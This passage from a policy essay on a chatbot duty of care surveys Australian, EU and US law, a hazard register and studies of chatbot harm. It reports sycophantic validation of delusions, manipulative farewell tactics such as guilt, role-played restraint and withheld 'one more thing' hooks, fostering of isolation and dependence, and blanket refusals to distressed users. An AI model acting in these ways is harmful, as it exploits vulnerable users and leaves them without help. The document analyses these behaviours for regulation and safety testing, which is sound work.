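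Australia has since gone further. Its Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care for online services in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists chatbot providers among those with the duty, which covers risks from a service's features and tools as well as its content. Companies must identify and reduce foreseeable harms in advance, according to The Record, quoted in Slashdot's *Australia Passes Tough Legislation Requiring Big Tech to Preempt Foreseeable Harms* (2026). The duty is close to what Woods and Perrin wanted.

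Australia's lower house added a category of harm for chatbots to the bill during its passage. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), citing the Guardian, gives the wording as conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships. Both elements are required, so a chatbot that is merely affectionate would not qualify. The amendment did not ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. It also did not cover adults' dependence, so a regulator would have to rely on the general duty to protect users from seriously harmful material and conduct in those cases.

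### Whether words can injure like machines

The lawyer Graham Smith objected to the Woods and Perrin proposal almost from the start. In *Take care with that social media duty of care* (2018), Smith examined the duties that owners of physical places owe their visitors, which concern personal injury and damage to property. The owner of a theme park must maintain the rides but has no duty to check what visitors say to each other.

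The law requires an owner to protect one visitor from another only in specific circumstances. Smith cites a case in which a football club was liable when visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off its dilapidated terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club knew that fans had done the same less than four months earlier. By contrast, the courts found that a members' club had not breached its duty when one guest suddenly stabbed two others, because there had been no sign that he was about to turn violent.

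Smith argues that words differ even from these cases. An assault causes an injury that anyone can verify, whereas distress at an insult involves "a human evaluating and reacting to what people say and write". A platform would have to predict the psychological effect of one stranger's words on another. The lower the threshold for harm, the more legitimate speech the platform would suppress to be safe. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court allowed an author to publish a memoir that graphically described the abuse he had suffered, despite a claim that it would cause his child psychiatric harm. The public had an interest in hearing the story, and the author had a right to tell it in brutal language.

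Part of this argument does not apply to chatbots, because there is no second visitor. Smith compares holding a platform responsible for its users' words to treating passengers' conversation like sparks from a locomotive. A chatbot's reply is much more like the sparks, because it comes from the company's own system. The developer can also test that system before release, which a bar owner cannot do with customers.

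The harm a chatbot's statement causes still depends on who hears it. "You are right to be suspicious" may reassure one person and feed another's delusion. But safety law already covers this kind of harm at work, where bullying and traumatic material injure people mostly through how they understand it. An employer has to control the harm it could reasonably foresee, but does not have to predict how every employee will react.

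Smith answers this as well, arguing that employment is an unusually close relationship and that the law has long attached wider duties to it than to the relationship between a park owner and a visitor. The comparison with employment probably holds for some chatbots and not others. Someone who has confided in an app every night for a year has a closer relationship with it than many employees have with their employer, while someone who uses a program to convert recipes to metric does not. This would support a stricter duty for companion chatbots, and for general-purpose assistants that people use in the same way.

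The danger to free expression also remains. Changing how a model behaves can deprive users of things they want to read, even though it silences no author. A developer that fears a fine may make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with anyone, including a bereaved parent. Woods and Perrin hoped to avoid this by regulating the design of a service rather than individual items of content. That is harder with a chatbot, because much of its design is visible only in what it writes. A regulator could still object to a pattern of behaviour, such as pleading with people who try to leave, without banning any subject.

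Smith returned to the comparison in *A ten point rule of law test* (2019), where he criticised the slogan that people deserve the same protection online as offline. He wrote that the proposed duty would almost certainly go well beyond any comparable duty offline. He is right that calling it a simple transfer conceals how much is new. A duty about flattery would also be new. Its supporters can cite the 1974 Act as a precedent for how such a duty works, but they have to use evidence of harm to show that this one is needed.

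### Users who choose the product and can leave

One objection to extending the duty is that a chatbot user can delete the app, whereas an employee can't easily leave a job because she needs the wages. On this view, people who dislike flattery can go elsewhere, and a regulator should respect the choice of those who like it.

Safety law does not depend on whether people could stay away. Visitors choose to go to a theme park, but the operator must still maintain the rides. An employer cannot defend a dangerous machine by arguing that the worker using it was free to resign. Choice matters more when people understand the risk, and the owner of a park need not warn visitors of obvious dangers. But people find sycophancy hard to recognise when they are the ones being flattered. Woods and Perrin made a similar point about social media, citing research in which 62 per cent of people did not realise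 that social media companies make money from their data.

Dependence also makes users less free to leave, because a product is much harder to give up once it has displaced the friends they would otherwise turn to. Few people would treat a ten-year-old's decision to keep talking to a chatbot as informed consent, yet children in Britain are more likely than adults to use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). About two-thirds of adults use them, and both groups turn to them for companionship.

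The argument from choice is strongest for an adult who knows what a companion chatbot is and wants one. Clear information and an easy way to change how the chatbot behaves would respect that choice better than a ban on affection. The argument is weak against a rule on manipulation, because manipulation bypasses the judgement that consent depends on.

### Who would speak for users

Worker consultation is harder to replace, because chatbot users have no elected representatives and those harmed most may be the happiest with the product.

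Woods and Perrin wanted the regulator to involve users and victims when it chose the tests for harm. They would not have let individuals complain to the regulator or sue for breach of the duty, but designated bodies could have brought a "super-complaint" about a general problem. Woodhouse explains that people can complain to Ofcom under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom cannot resolve individual cases, but it can use complaints to judge whether a service is doing enough. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Australians, unlike individuals under Woods and Perrin's proposal, will have new powers to pursue damages.

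None of these fully replaces a safety representative. A charity can describe the people who come to it for help, but it does not share a workplace with them. A lawsuit usually comes after the injury. Developers could partly fill the gap by surveying users and their families and by paying a panel of regular users to review planned changes. The panel should also include former users, since a survey of current users will miss anyone who left because the product harmed them.

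### Benefits and paternalism

People use chatbots to learn, rehearse difficult conversations and have company late at night. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that lawmakers in a moral panic could take these benefits away. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, she counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in the US states. She argues that many copy ineffective approaches from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

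A general duty in some ways addresses Ambrose's concerns better than the bills she criticises. It does not prohibit a product merely because it is risky, and it lets developers look for the least disruptive way to reduce the risk. But Ambrose would wait until harms are documented, while Woods and Perrin would act once there is good reason to expect them. This difference matters for a product that millions of people may adopt before anyone finishes a long-term study, though less so if the early precautions impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

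The legal test also has a weakness, because Safe Work Australia's five considerations for what is reasonably practicable include the cost of a control but not any benefit the hazard has for the person exposed to it. This seldom matters with dust or noise, which do workers no good, but it matters a great deal with a chatbot's warmth. If a developer makes its product colder, some dependent users may do better, but some isolated users may lose their main source of comfort. A law for chatbots should require the regulator to count that loss explicitly, because the developer might otherwise count only its own lost revenue.

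The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how to tell engagement from dependency.

### Free speech in the United States

American developers can also argue that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. If it is, a government that regulates its content may have to meet a very demanding standard.

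In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product under product liability law where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

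The ruling is often cited for more than the court decided. It was a preliminary decision by a trial court and does not bind other courts. The court also left open the possibility that the output would count as speech once the facts were known. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeal court resolved the question in her case.

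Even if chatbot output is speech, some rules might survive a free-speech challenge. A requirement to assess risks, or to stop using guilt to prolong a session, concerns the product's design more than the opinions it expresses. A rule against agreeing with users about politics would be much more vulnerable. The distinction is hardest to draw for sycophancy, because the design fault is a tendency to express agreement.

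### Product law that already covers mental health

If a chatbot is a product, regulators may not need to extend a workplace duty to the public, because European product law protects consumers directly and has begun to recognise psychological harm.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is the nearest European counterpart to a general safety duty for consumer goods. It requires businesses to sell only safe products. Businesses must consider a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions, where relevant, when they assess its safety. The preamble refers to the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's, but it is not binding on its own. The Regulation also defines a product as an "item", so it is open to dispute whether software sold without a device is covered.

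The Toy Safety Regulation of 2025 explicitly requires that toys not endanger children's health, including their psychological and mental health, well-being and cognitive development. Manufacturers must assess the hazards before sale. A talking bear with a language model inside clearly has to meet this standard, but the same model in an app on a parent's phone probably does not, even if the child has the same conversation with it. Most of the Regulation will not apply until August 2030.

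The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which would cover diagnosed depression but not ordinary distress or a habit of staying up late with a chatbot. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. A manufacturer may also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

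Smith's problem also arises under the Directive, in a different form. Under the Directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. A developer could argue that a harmful reply is content. A claimant could answer that the reply came from defective software, and that the defect lies in how the model responds to vulnerable people. National courts will have to decide. If they accept the developer's argument, the Directive will be much less useful to chatbot users.

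The closest match in method is BS 8611, a British standard for robots first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. It guides designers through identifying ethical hazards, assessing the risks and reducing them. It counts damage to psychological well-being as an ethical harm, and the hazards it discusses include deception, addiction and people's tendency to treat a robot as human. All of these could arise in a companion chatbot. However, the standard is voluntary and is written for robots, so chatbot developers can choose whether to follow it and can apply it only by analogy.

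## Identifying which chatbot behaviours count as hazards

Employers usually start looking for hazards with a list, and Safe Work Australia's list of fourteen common hazards is a reasonable starting point for chatbots too. An unofficial comparison of the definitions suggests that eight of the fourteen could arise in a private conversation with a chatbot, five arise only at work, and one does not apply to software. The list leaves out flattery and emotional attachment, so a regulator would also have to learn from people who say that chatbots have harmed them.

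### Sorting the fourteen workplace hazards

Bullying, harassment, aggression and conflict are the workplace hazards that apply most easily to chatbots, because they describe conduct. Safe Work Australia defines bullying as repeated unreasonable behaviour towards workers that creates a risk to health and safety. Sexual harassment is unwelcome sexual conduct that a reasonable person would realise might offend, humiliate or intimidate someone. Neither definition depends on intent, so an inspector could apply both to a program. A chatbot that sends sexual messages to someone who asked for help with homework would meet the definition of sexual harassment. A chatbot that plays a lover for an adult who wants this would not, because the conduct is welcome.

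Traumatic material transfers as well, since a chatbot can describe abuse or illness in distressing detail to someone who asked for something else.

Isolation is harder to apply to chatbots. In the code, remote or isolated work means long travel times or poor access to help, as for a community nurse in a remote area. A chatbot user may live with other people and have their friends' numbers on the same phone. The chatbot may make them less inclined to look for help, even though it doesn't cut off their access to it.

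The workplace hazard of low control applies only partly to chatbots, because users can usually close the app. It applies most clearly when a chatbot ignores an instruction, such as a request to end the conversation, or when users cannot switch off a behaviour they dislike.

At work, badly managed change includes failing to consult people or give them important information. Users of a companion app can face something similar when the developer alters a character they are attached to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes user reports of reactions resembling grief after the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. A developer that removes one hazard abruptly could therefore create another.

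Five hazards apply only in a workplace: job demands, poor support, lack of role clarity, inadequate reward and recognition, and poor organisational justice. A chatbot can contribute to them if it assigns tasks or stands in for a supervisor, but someone chatting at home has no workload, job description or prospect of promotion. Safe Work Australia warns about jobs with too little positive feedback under inadequate reward and recognition, but does not mention excessive positive feedback.

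The remaining hazard is a poor physical environment, such as noise, heat or bad lighting, which has no equivalent in software.

WorkSafe Victoria's *Appendix C* lists sixteen examples instead of fourteen. A regulator could add excessive validation to such a list without changing the method.

### Coercion

The national code has no separate entry for coercion, but four entries cover parts of it. Violence and aggression includes threats and physical intimidation, and bullying covers repeated pressure. Harassment includes harmful behaviour that happens only once and so is not bullying. Low job control covers the loss of choice.

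If a user says goodbye and the chatbot role-plays grabbing their arm and forbids them to leave, that single message fits aggression or harassment. The same message every night looks more like bullying. Gentler pressure is harder to classify. A plea that makes the user feel guilty might count as unreasonable behaviour if the chatbot repeats it, but a hint that the chatbot has a secret to tell fits none of the four entries, even if it keeps the user online for longer. Naming the behaviour itself as a hazard is simpler than arguing about which category it belongs to.

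### Hazards that feel good

Most workplace hazards are unpleasant, so an employer who asks workers how they feel has a fair chance of finding the problem. Safe Work Australia warns employers that workers may not use the official terms for hazards and may instead say, for example, that they are burnt-out, scared, humiliated, angry, confused or unable to sleep.

Satisfaction surveys could mislead a chatbot developer by recording potentially harmful interactions as successes. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant feels encouraged, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may feel understood for the first time in years. Workers who keep quiet about hazards usually know that something is wrong but expect no good to come of reporting it, whereas a contented chatbot user may not see anything to report.

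In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such harm is hard to detect. They define affective harm as an effect on a person's emotional life that damages their well-being or autonomy, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". They argue that emotions influence what people notice, so a system that gradually changes someone's emotional responses also changes which losses that person would notice. On this account, a man who has stopped caring about his friends may not experience their absence as a loss.

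The theory is plausible, but a regulator could misuse it. If a user's denial of harm can never count as evidence, the regulator could call almost any enjoyable habit harmful. A regulator who wants to overrule what users say about themselves should have evidence that others can check, such as missed work, lost sleep or seeing friends less often.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that people linked to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, collected the accounts through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

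The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Across all the accounts, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 mentioned a relationship breakdown, 39 mentioned a hospital admission and four described a suicide.

Users' own accounts and those by other people differed most on isolation and loss of insight (no longer recognising that something was wrong). Raters found isolation in 30.5 per cent of users' own accounts and 84.4 per cent of those by other people, and loss of insight in 22.1 and 60.0 per cent respectively.

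These gaps would be expected if people often fail to notice the harm in themselves, but there are other explanations. The two groups described different people, and relatives may come forward mainly in the worst cases. The relatives' form also asked outright whether the person had become isolated, which probably widened the gap in reported isolation. It did not ask about insight, although it asked whether the person thought the AI was conscious or alive. All the accounts came from people who wanted to report harm, and nobody verified what they said. Morrin and colleagues treat the results as an early warning that cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

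### What this does to surveys and consultation

Surveys are still useful if they ask about events instead of satisfaction. A developer could ask users how many hours they spent with the chatbot last week, whom they last confided in, and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. Repeating the questions every few months would show whether users' lives were changing in ways they had not noticed.

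Chatbot developers also have much better records than most employers. They can see how long sessions last, whether people talk through the night and how many messages they send after saying goodbye, and they can ask people who quit the service why they left. Morrin and colleagues defined intensive use as chatting for most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. Raters found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts. A developer could use a similar threshold to decide which patterns to investigate, although someone using the chatbot to draft a novel might also meet it.

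Relatives and friends may notice changes that the user does not. A developer could hardly contact them without the user's consent, but it could give them a way to report concerns, as the Human Line Project did. These reports would also need checking, since a parent may simply disapprove of an adult child's relationship with a chatbot.

### Building a list from experience

The broadest list of chatbot hazards comes from a survey of people who have lived with mental health problems. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) recruited 283 adults in the United States between July and September 2024, mostly through a paid product-testing website. Each described up to three occasions when a conversation with an AI had affected them badly. After discarding unusable answers, the researchers had 290 incidents from 279 people.

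They sorted these into 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. In safety law terms, the behaviours roughly correspond to hazards and the impacts to harms, while the contexts help identify who is most at risk. The researchers then presented the scheme to seven representatives of mental health communities.

Some of the behaviours are familiar faults of AI, such as false information and bias. Others concern how a chatbot treats people, such as insisting on its own version of events, ignoring distress, or refusing to help without explaining why. The list also includes over-accommodation, which covers excessive agreement and flattery. The impacts include emotional attachment, a preference for AI over human company, social withdrawal and a loss of agency. About half the incidents interfered with the person's daily activities.

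Chandra and colleagues also found that the same behaviour could harm people in different ways. They illustrate this with short stories that combine several survey responses. In one, a restless but fairly stable man receives a harmful suggestion and stops trusting the AI. In another, the AI tells a woman struggling with her body image to "regain discipline", and her physical health suffers. These two cases would look the same on a hazard list that left out the user's circumstances.

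This list would tend to miss hazards that feel good, because the survey admitted only people who had already noticed a bad effect. The researchers' example of over-accommodation is an irritating form of sycophancy, in which a chatbot kept apologising and gave a completely different answer each time. A user who enjoyed being flattered would have had no incident to describe. The list is also limited because more than three-quarters of the participants were aged 18 to 35, and they were describing the products of 2024.

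Online forums have a similar bias. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to help group 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities into 14 themes. One community is about the dangers of AI and the other is for people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots. Difficulty with self-regulation, which includes dependency and relapse, was the most common concern, as one would expect given the second community's purpose. Still, the posts describe compulsive use and attempts to stop that a single survey might miss.

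Chat logs depend less on what people remember or recognise. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 types of message, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label all the messages. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time.

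The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Infatuated users may talk for longer anyway, so this does not show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations.

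The total for sycophancy is less reliable. Moore and colleagues put it at more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 80 per cent in another. Their definition also includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist does too. The narrower categories, such as dismissing contrary evidence or claiming to understand the user better than anyone else, are more useful for a hazard list.

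A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Chatbots might flatter people just as often in conversations that do no harm. Both Moore and colleagues and Morrin and colleagues obtained cases through the Human Line Project. Some of the same people may appear in both studies, so the two do not confirm each other independently.

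These biases matter less at this step than later, because a developer can't easily claim that a behaviour researchers have found in real conversations was unforeseeable. The studies cannot show how likely the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. That would require trials with a comparison group.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Pressure on users who say goodbye is unusually easy to study, because they have just said that they want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and more than half did so in the most engaged conversations.

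The researchers next audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app, and two people classified the replies. Five of the apps used at least one manipulative tactic in an average of 37.4 per cent of their replies:

- PolyBuzz: 59.0 per cent
- Talkie: 57.0 per cent
- Replika: 31.0 per cent
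- Character.AI: 26.5 per cent
- Chai: 13.5 per cent

The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support well-being, used none. If it were included, the average would be about 31 per cent.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then sent a goodbye chosen from a short menu. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

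| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the goodbye in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds |
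| Coercive restraint | Role-plays holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | Wishes the user well | Not applicable | 16 seconds |

The audit percentages add up to more than 100, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times as many messages, but the absolute increase was small. People sent an average of 3.6 further messages after the hint about one more thing, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. The extra time was less than a minute and a half.

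Questionnaires linked the longer conversations to curiosity and anger, and found no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. A developer that counted these messages as engagement would be including some from people who were trying to leave.

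In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so its effect does not seem to depend on an established relationship.

The last experiment asked 1,137 people to read a short exchange with a fictional app and judge it. Begging and role-played restraint made them more likely to say that they would stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The hint about one more thing had no significant effect on any of these. Participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently did not mind enough to act on it. These results complicate De Freitas's remark to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation of this kind.

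A company that relied on complaints to identify hazards would probably remove the crudest tactics first and leave in place the one that keeps people in conversation longest.

The experiments did not measure psychological harm. The researchers told American adults to say goodbye to a chatbot, and most of them had no attachment to it. People who talk to the same companion every night might feel more guilt, or they might have learned to ignore the pleading. De Freitas and colleagues also could not tell whether developers had written these tactics into their apps or the models had learned them in training. A safety regulator would not need to know this to treat the behaviour as a hazard.

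### A hazard register for four behaviours

Safe Work Australia's risk register template has columns for how often, how long and how severely people are exposed to each hazard, as well as the controls and who is responsible for them. Filling in those columns requires data about a particular product. A first register for chatbots can be simpler and record what triggers each behaviour, who is most at risk and what a reviewer could observe.

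| Hazard | Trigger | People most at risk | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic validation | The user presents a belief, plan or grievance and looks for agreement | People with grandiose or suspicious beliefs; people with nobody else to contradict them | The chatbot endorses a claim without evidence, exaggerates its importance or explains away contrary facts |
| Pressure at farewell | The user says goodbye or asks to stop | Heavy users; people who feel responsible for the chatbot; possibly teenagers | The reply expresses hurt, demands an answer, hints at something withheld or ignores the goodbye |
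| Encouragement of isolation | The user mentions loneliness or a quarrel with someone close | People who are already lonely; teenagers who confide in chatbots instead of people | The chatbot claims to understand the user better than others do, or discourages contact with them without good reason |
| Simulated romantic reciprocity | The user expresses love or attraction | People who believe the chatbot is conscious; lonely users of companion apps; children | The chatbot declares love or desire as its own feeling, or continues a romantic story that the user has begun to treat as real |

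The column on people at risk is the least certain, because most of the evidence comes from people who were already in trouble. Grandiose beliefs appeared in more than half of the accounts in which Morrin and colleagues' raters found delusions, which supports the first row. Teenagers are listed mainly because so many are exposed. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72 per cent had tried AI companions and 52 per cent used them regularly. As many as a third had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person.

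Pressure at farewell is the easiest behaviour to recognise, but a reviewer still needs some judgement. A friend who remembers one more thing as someone is leaving normally just says it, whereas the hook works by withholding the information. A reminder to take medication, stated in full, should not count.

The evidence that chatbots encourage isolation is the weakest. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 20 of the 95 users who wrote about themselves reported that the chatbot had claimed a special connection with them. But lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot, so their isolation may have come first. Advice to avoid someone can also be sound, for example when the user describes a violent partner. Reviewers would have to read enough of the conversation to tell whether the advice was justified and whether the chatbot suggested anyone else who could help.

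Romantic reciprocity is the most contested entry in the register because many adults want it. De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). By contrast, raters found romantic attachment in only 15 of Morrin and colleagues' 185 accounts. Romantic reciprocity still belongs in the register, since a hazard only has to be capable of causing harm, and listing it does not ban it. The boundary with fiction needs particular care. One of the people Moore and colleagues studied began by using a chatbot to write stories and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

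Users of Safe Work Australia's template also record which other hazards may interact with each entry. Suppose a lonely man tells a companion app that he loves it, and it replies that it loves him too. He mentions an argument with his sister, and it agrees that she has never understood him. When he says goodnight, it asks him not to leave it alone. A reviewer who scored each reply separately might judge the chatbot only slightly clingy, and miss that it had taken his side against his sister and then kept him from going to bed.

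## Testing a model for these hazards before release

A developer can test for this pattern before release by having a second language model play a lonely man. The developer can let the two models talk for twenty turns and count how often the chatbot sides with the man against his sister or delays him when he tries to say goodnight. Since 2025, researchers have run thousands of simulated conversations like this and found large differences between products, but they have not agreed on how many failures are too many.

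### From a hazard to a score

The tester first chooses one behaviour from the hazard register and defines it narrowly enough for two readers to agree on most examples. For instance, "discourages the user from contacting a friend or relative, without a safety reason" is easier to apply than "encourages isolation", which is too vague.

The tester then builds a simulated user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers give a language model a persona, a hidden goal and a series of moves, each planned for a particular turn. Before every message, the model writes a short plan that takes account of the chatbot's last reply and leads towards the next move. The researchers instruct it to write brief messages and reveal things gradually, and they vary the typing so the text looks less polished. The lonely man might declare his love at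 turn 5, mention the quarrel at turn 10 and say goodnight at turn 18.

The tester runs the conversation many times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. A judge then labels the replies. Reading thousands of conversations is slow for people, so many researchers use another language model as the judge and have people check a sample. Finally, the tester compares the share of failures with a maximum, such as one conversation in a hundred.

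The simulated user deliberately gives the chatbot chances to misbehave, so a 15 per cent failure rate in a test does not mean that 15 per cent of ordinary replies are harmful.

### What a single reply leaves out

Many earlier tests sent a chatbot one message and scored one reply. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists benchmarks including DarkBench, which looks for manipulative design ("dark patterns"), and ELEPHANT, whose paper extends the idea of sycophancy from agreeing about facts to protecting a user's self-image. Both mainly score individual replies. The former US regulators who compiled the list also wanted to know whether companies had compared short sessions with long ones that use memory.

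Newer benchmarks use whole conversations. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy over several turns and is designed not to penalise empathy. It found sycophancy rates of 38 to 42 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57 to 64 per cent for GLM 5.3 and 67 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on which model played the user.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that single-message tests mislead. The researchers wrote an everyday conversation of 21 turns, in which a user asks for help with tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. They worked with three community mental health support workers to add five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user mentions poor sleep, poor appetite and withdrawing from other people. None of the remarks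 describes an emergency, but together they are worrying. The user made all five remarks in the last message in some conversations, and made one remark every fifth message in others.

Two of the support workers independently decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside to deal with the concern first. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and scored the reply at turn 21.

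| Model | Met the standard, remarks in one message | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely lowered their expectations when the remarks were spread out instead of sent in a single message, but four of the models almost never met those expectations. A tester who used only the single message would have concluded that GPT-5.5 responds well more than half the time.

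This study measures a failure to respond to distress, which is different from flattery or manipulation, but a tester could use the same design to test for sycophancy. The simulated user could make five small complaints about his sister, first all at once and then over an evening, to show whether the chatbot is more likely to side against her when he makes them one at a time.

### Simulations based on real cases

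Researchers who invent their own scenarios may test only the dangers they already expect. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) instead based the scenarios in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* on 18 reported cases in which people had come to serious harm after using a chatbot, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised the chatbot's behaviour and the outcome in each case, then wrote five variations of every case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, producing 2,160 scenarios.

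For each scenario, GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how the condition develops. In one addiction scenario, a young child begins by telling the chatbot about her puppy. She later arrives late for ballet because she would rather practise with the chatbot, and in the last stage she panics when it doesn't answer. The researchers sent the scripted messages from all the scenarios to four models: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Euryale, a model popular for role-play. This produced 157,054 pairs of messages and replies. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It labelled 37 per cent of the replies after the opening small talk as making further harm more likely.

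GPT-5 and Gemma did worst when the signs of crisis were subtle. GPT-5's share of harmful replies fell from 20.8 per cent in the first stage of a crisis to 6.9 per cent in the fourth, and Gemma's fell from 50.9 to 31.7 per cent. In one suicide scenario, the user describes setting bills to pay automatically and preparing a folder of documents for a niece, and Gemma praises this as practical and brave. Everyday flattery and growing dependence look much more like the early stages than the late ones. Euryale did poorly throughout and worst in the fifth stage, when 86.5 per cent of its replies were harmful. Only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage.

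Software sorted the 51,693 harmful replies into fifteen patterns in four groups. The largest group (35.1 per cent) played down the user's distress. Another 29.8 per cent offered misguided support, 22.5 per cent encouraged aggression and 12.6 per cent encouraged disordered eating. Three of the fifteen patterns have the same label, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", so the patterns are not all clearly distinct.

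Two of the smaller patterns are especially relevant to companion chatbots. In one, the chatbot romanticises the user's attachment to an AI. Gemma, for instance, told a user grieving over a discontinued model that the pain was proof of a "genuine connection" and promised to stay. The other consists almost entirely of Llama replying "I can't help with that" to people in distress. A developer that tried to prevent the first pattern by training its model to refuse every emotional message would produce the second.

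The study's design probably affects the totals. The user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies, so the study cannot show whether a good answer would have helped. The judge was also given the harmful outcome that each scenario was meant to produce, which may have made its scoring stricter. Although the conversations were long, the judge scored each reply without the earlier messages, almost as in a single-reply test.

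### Tests of the apps people use

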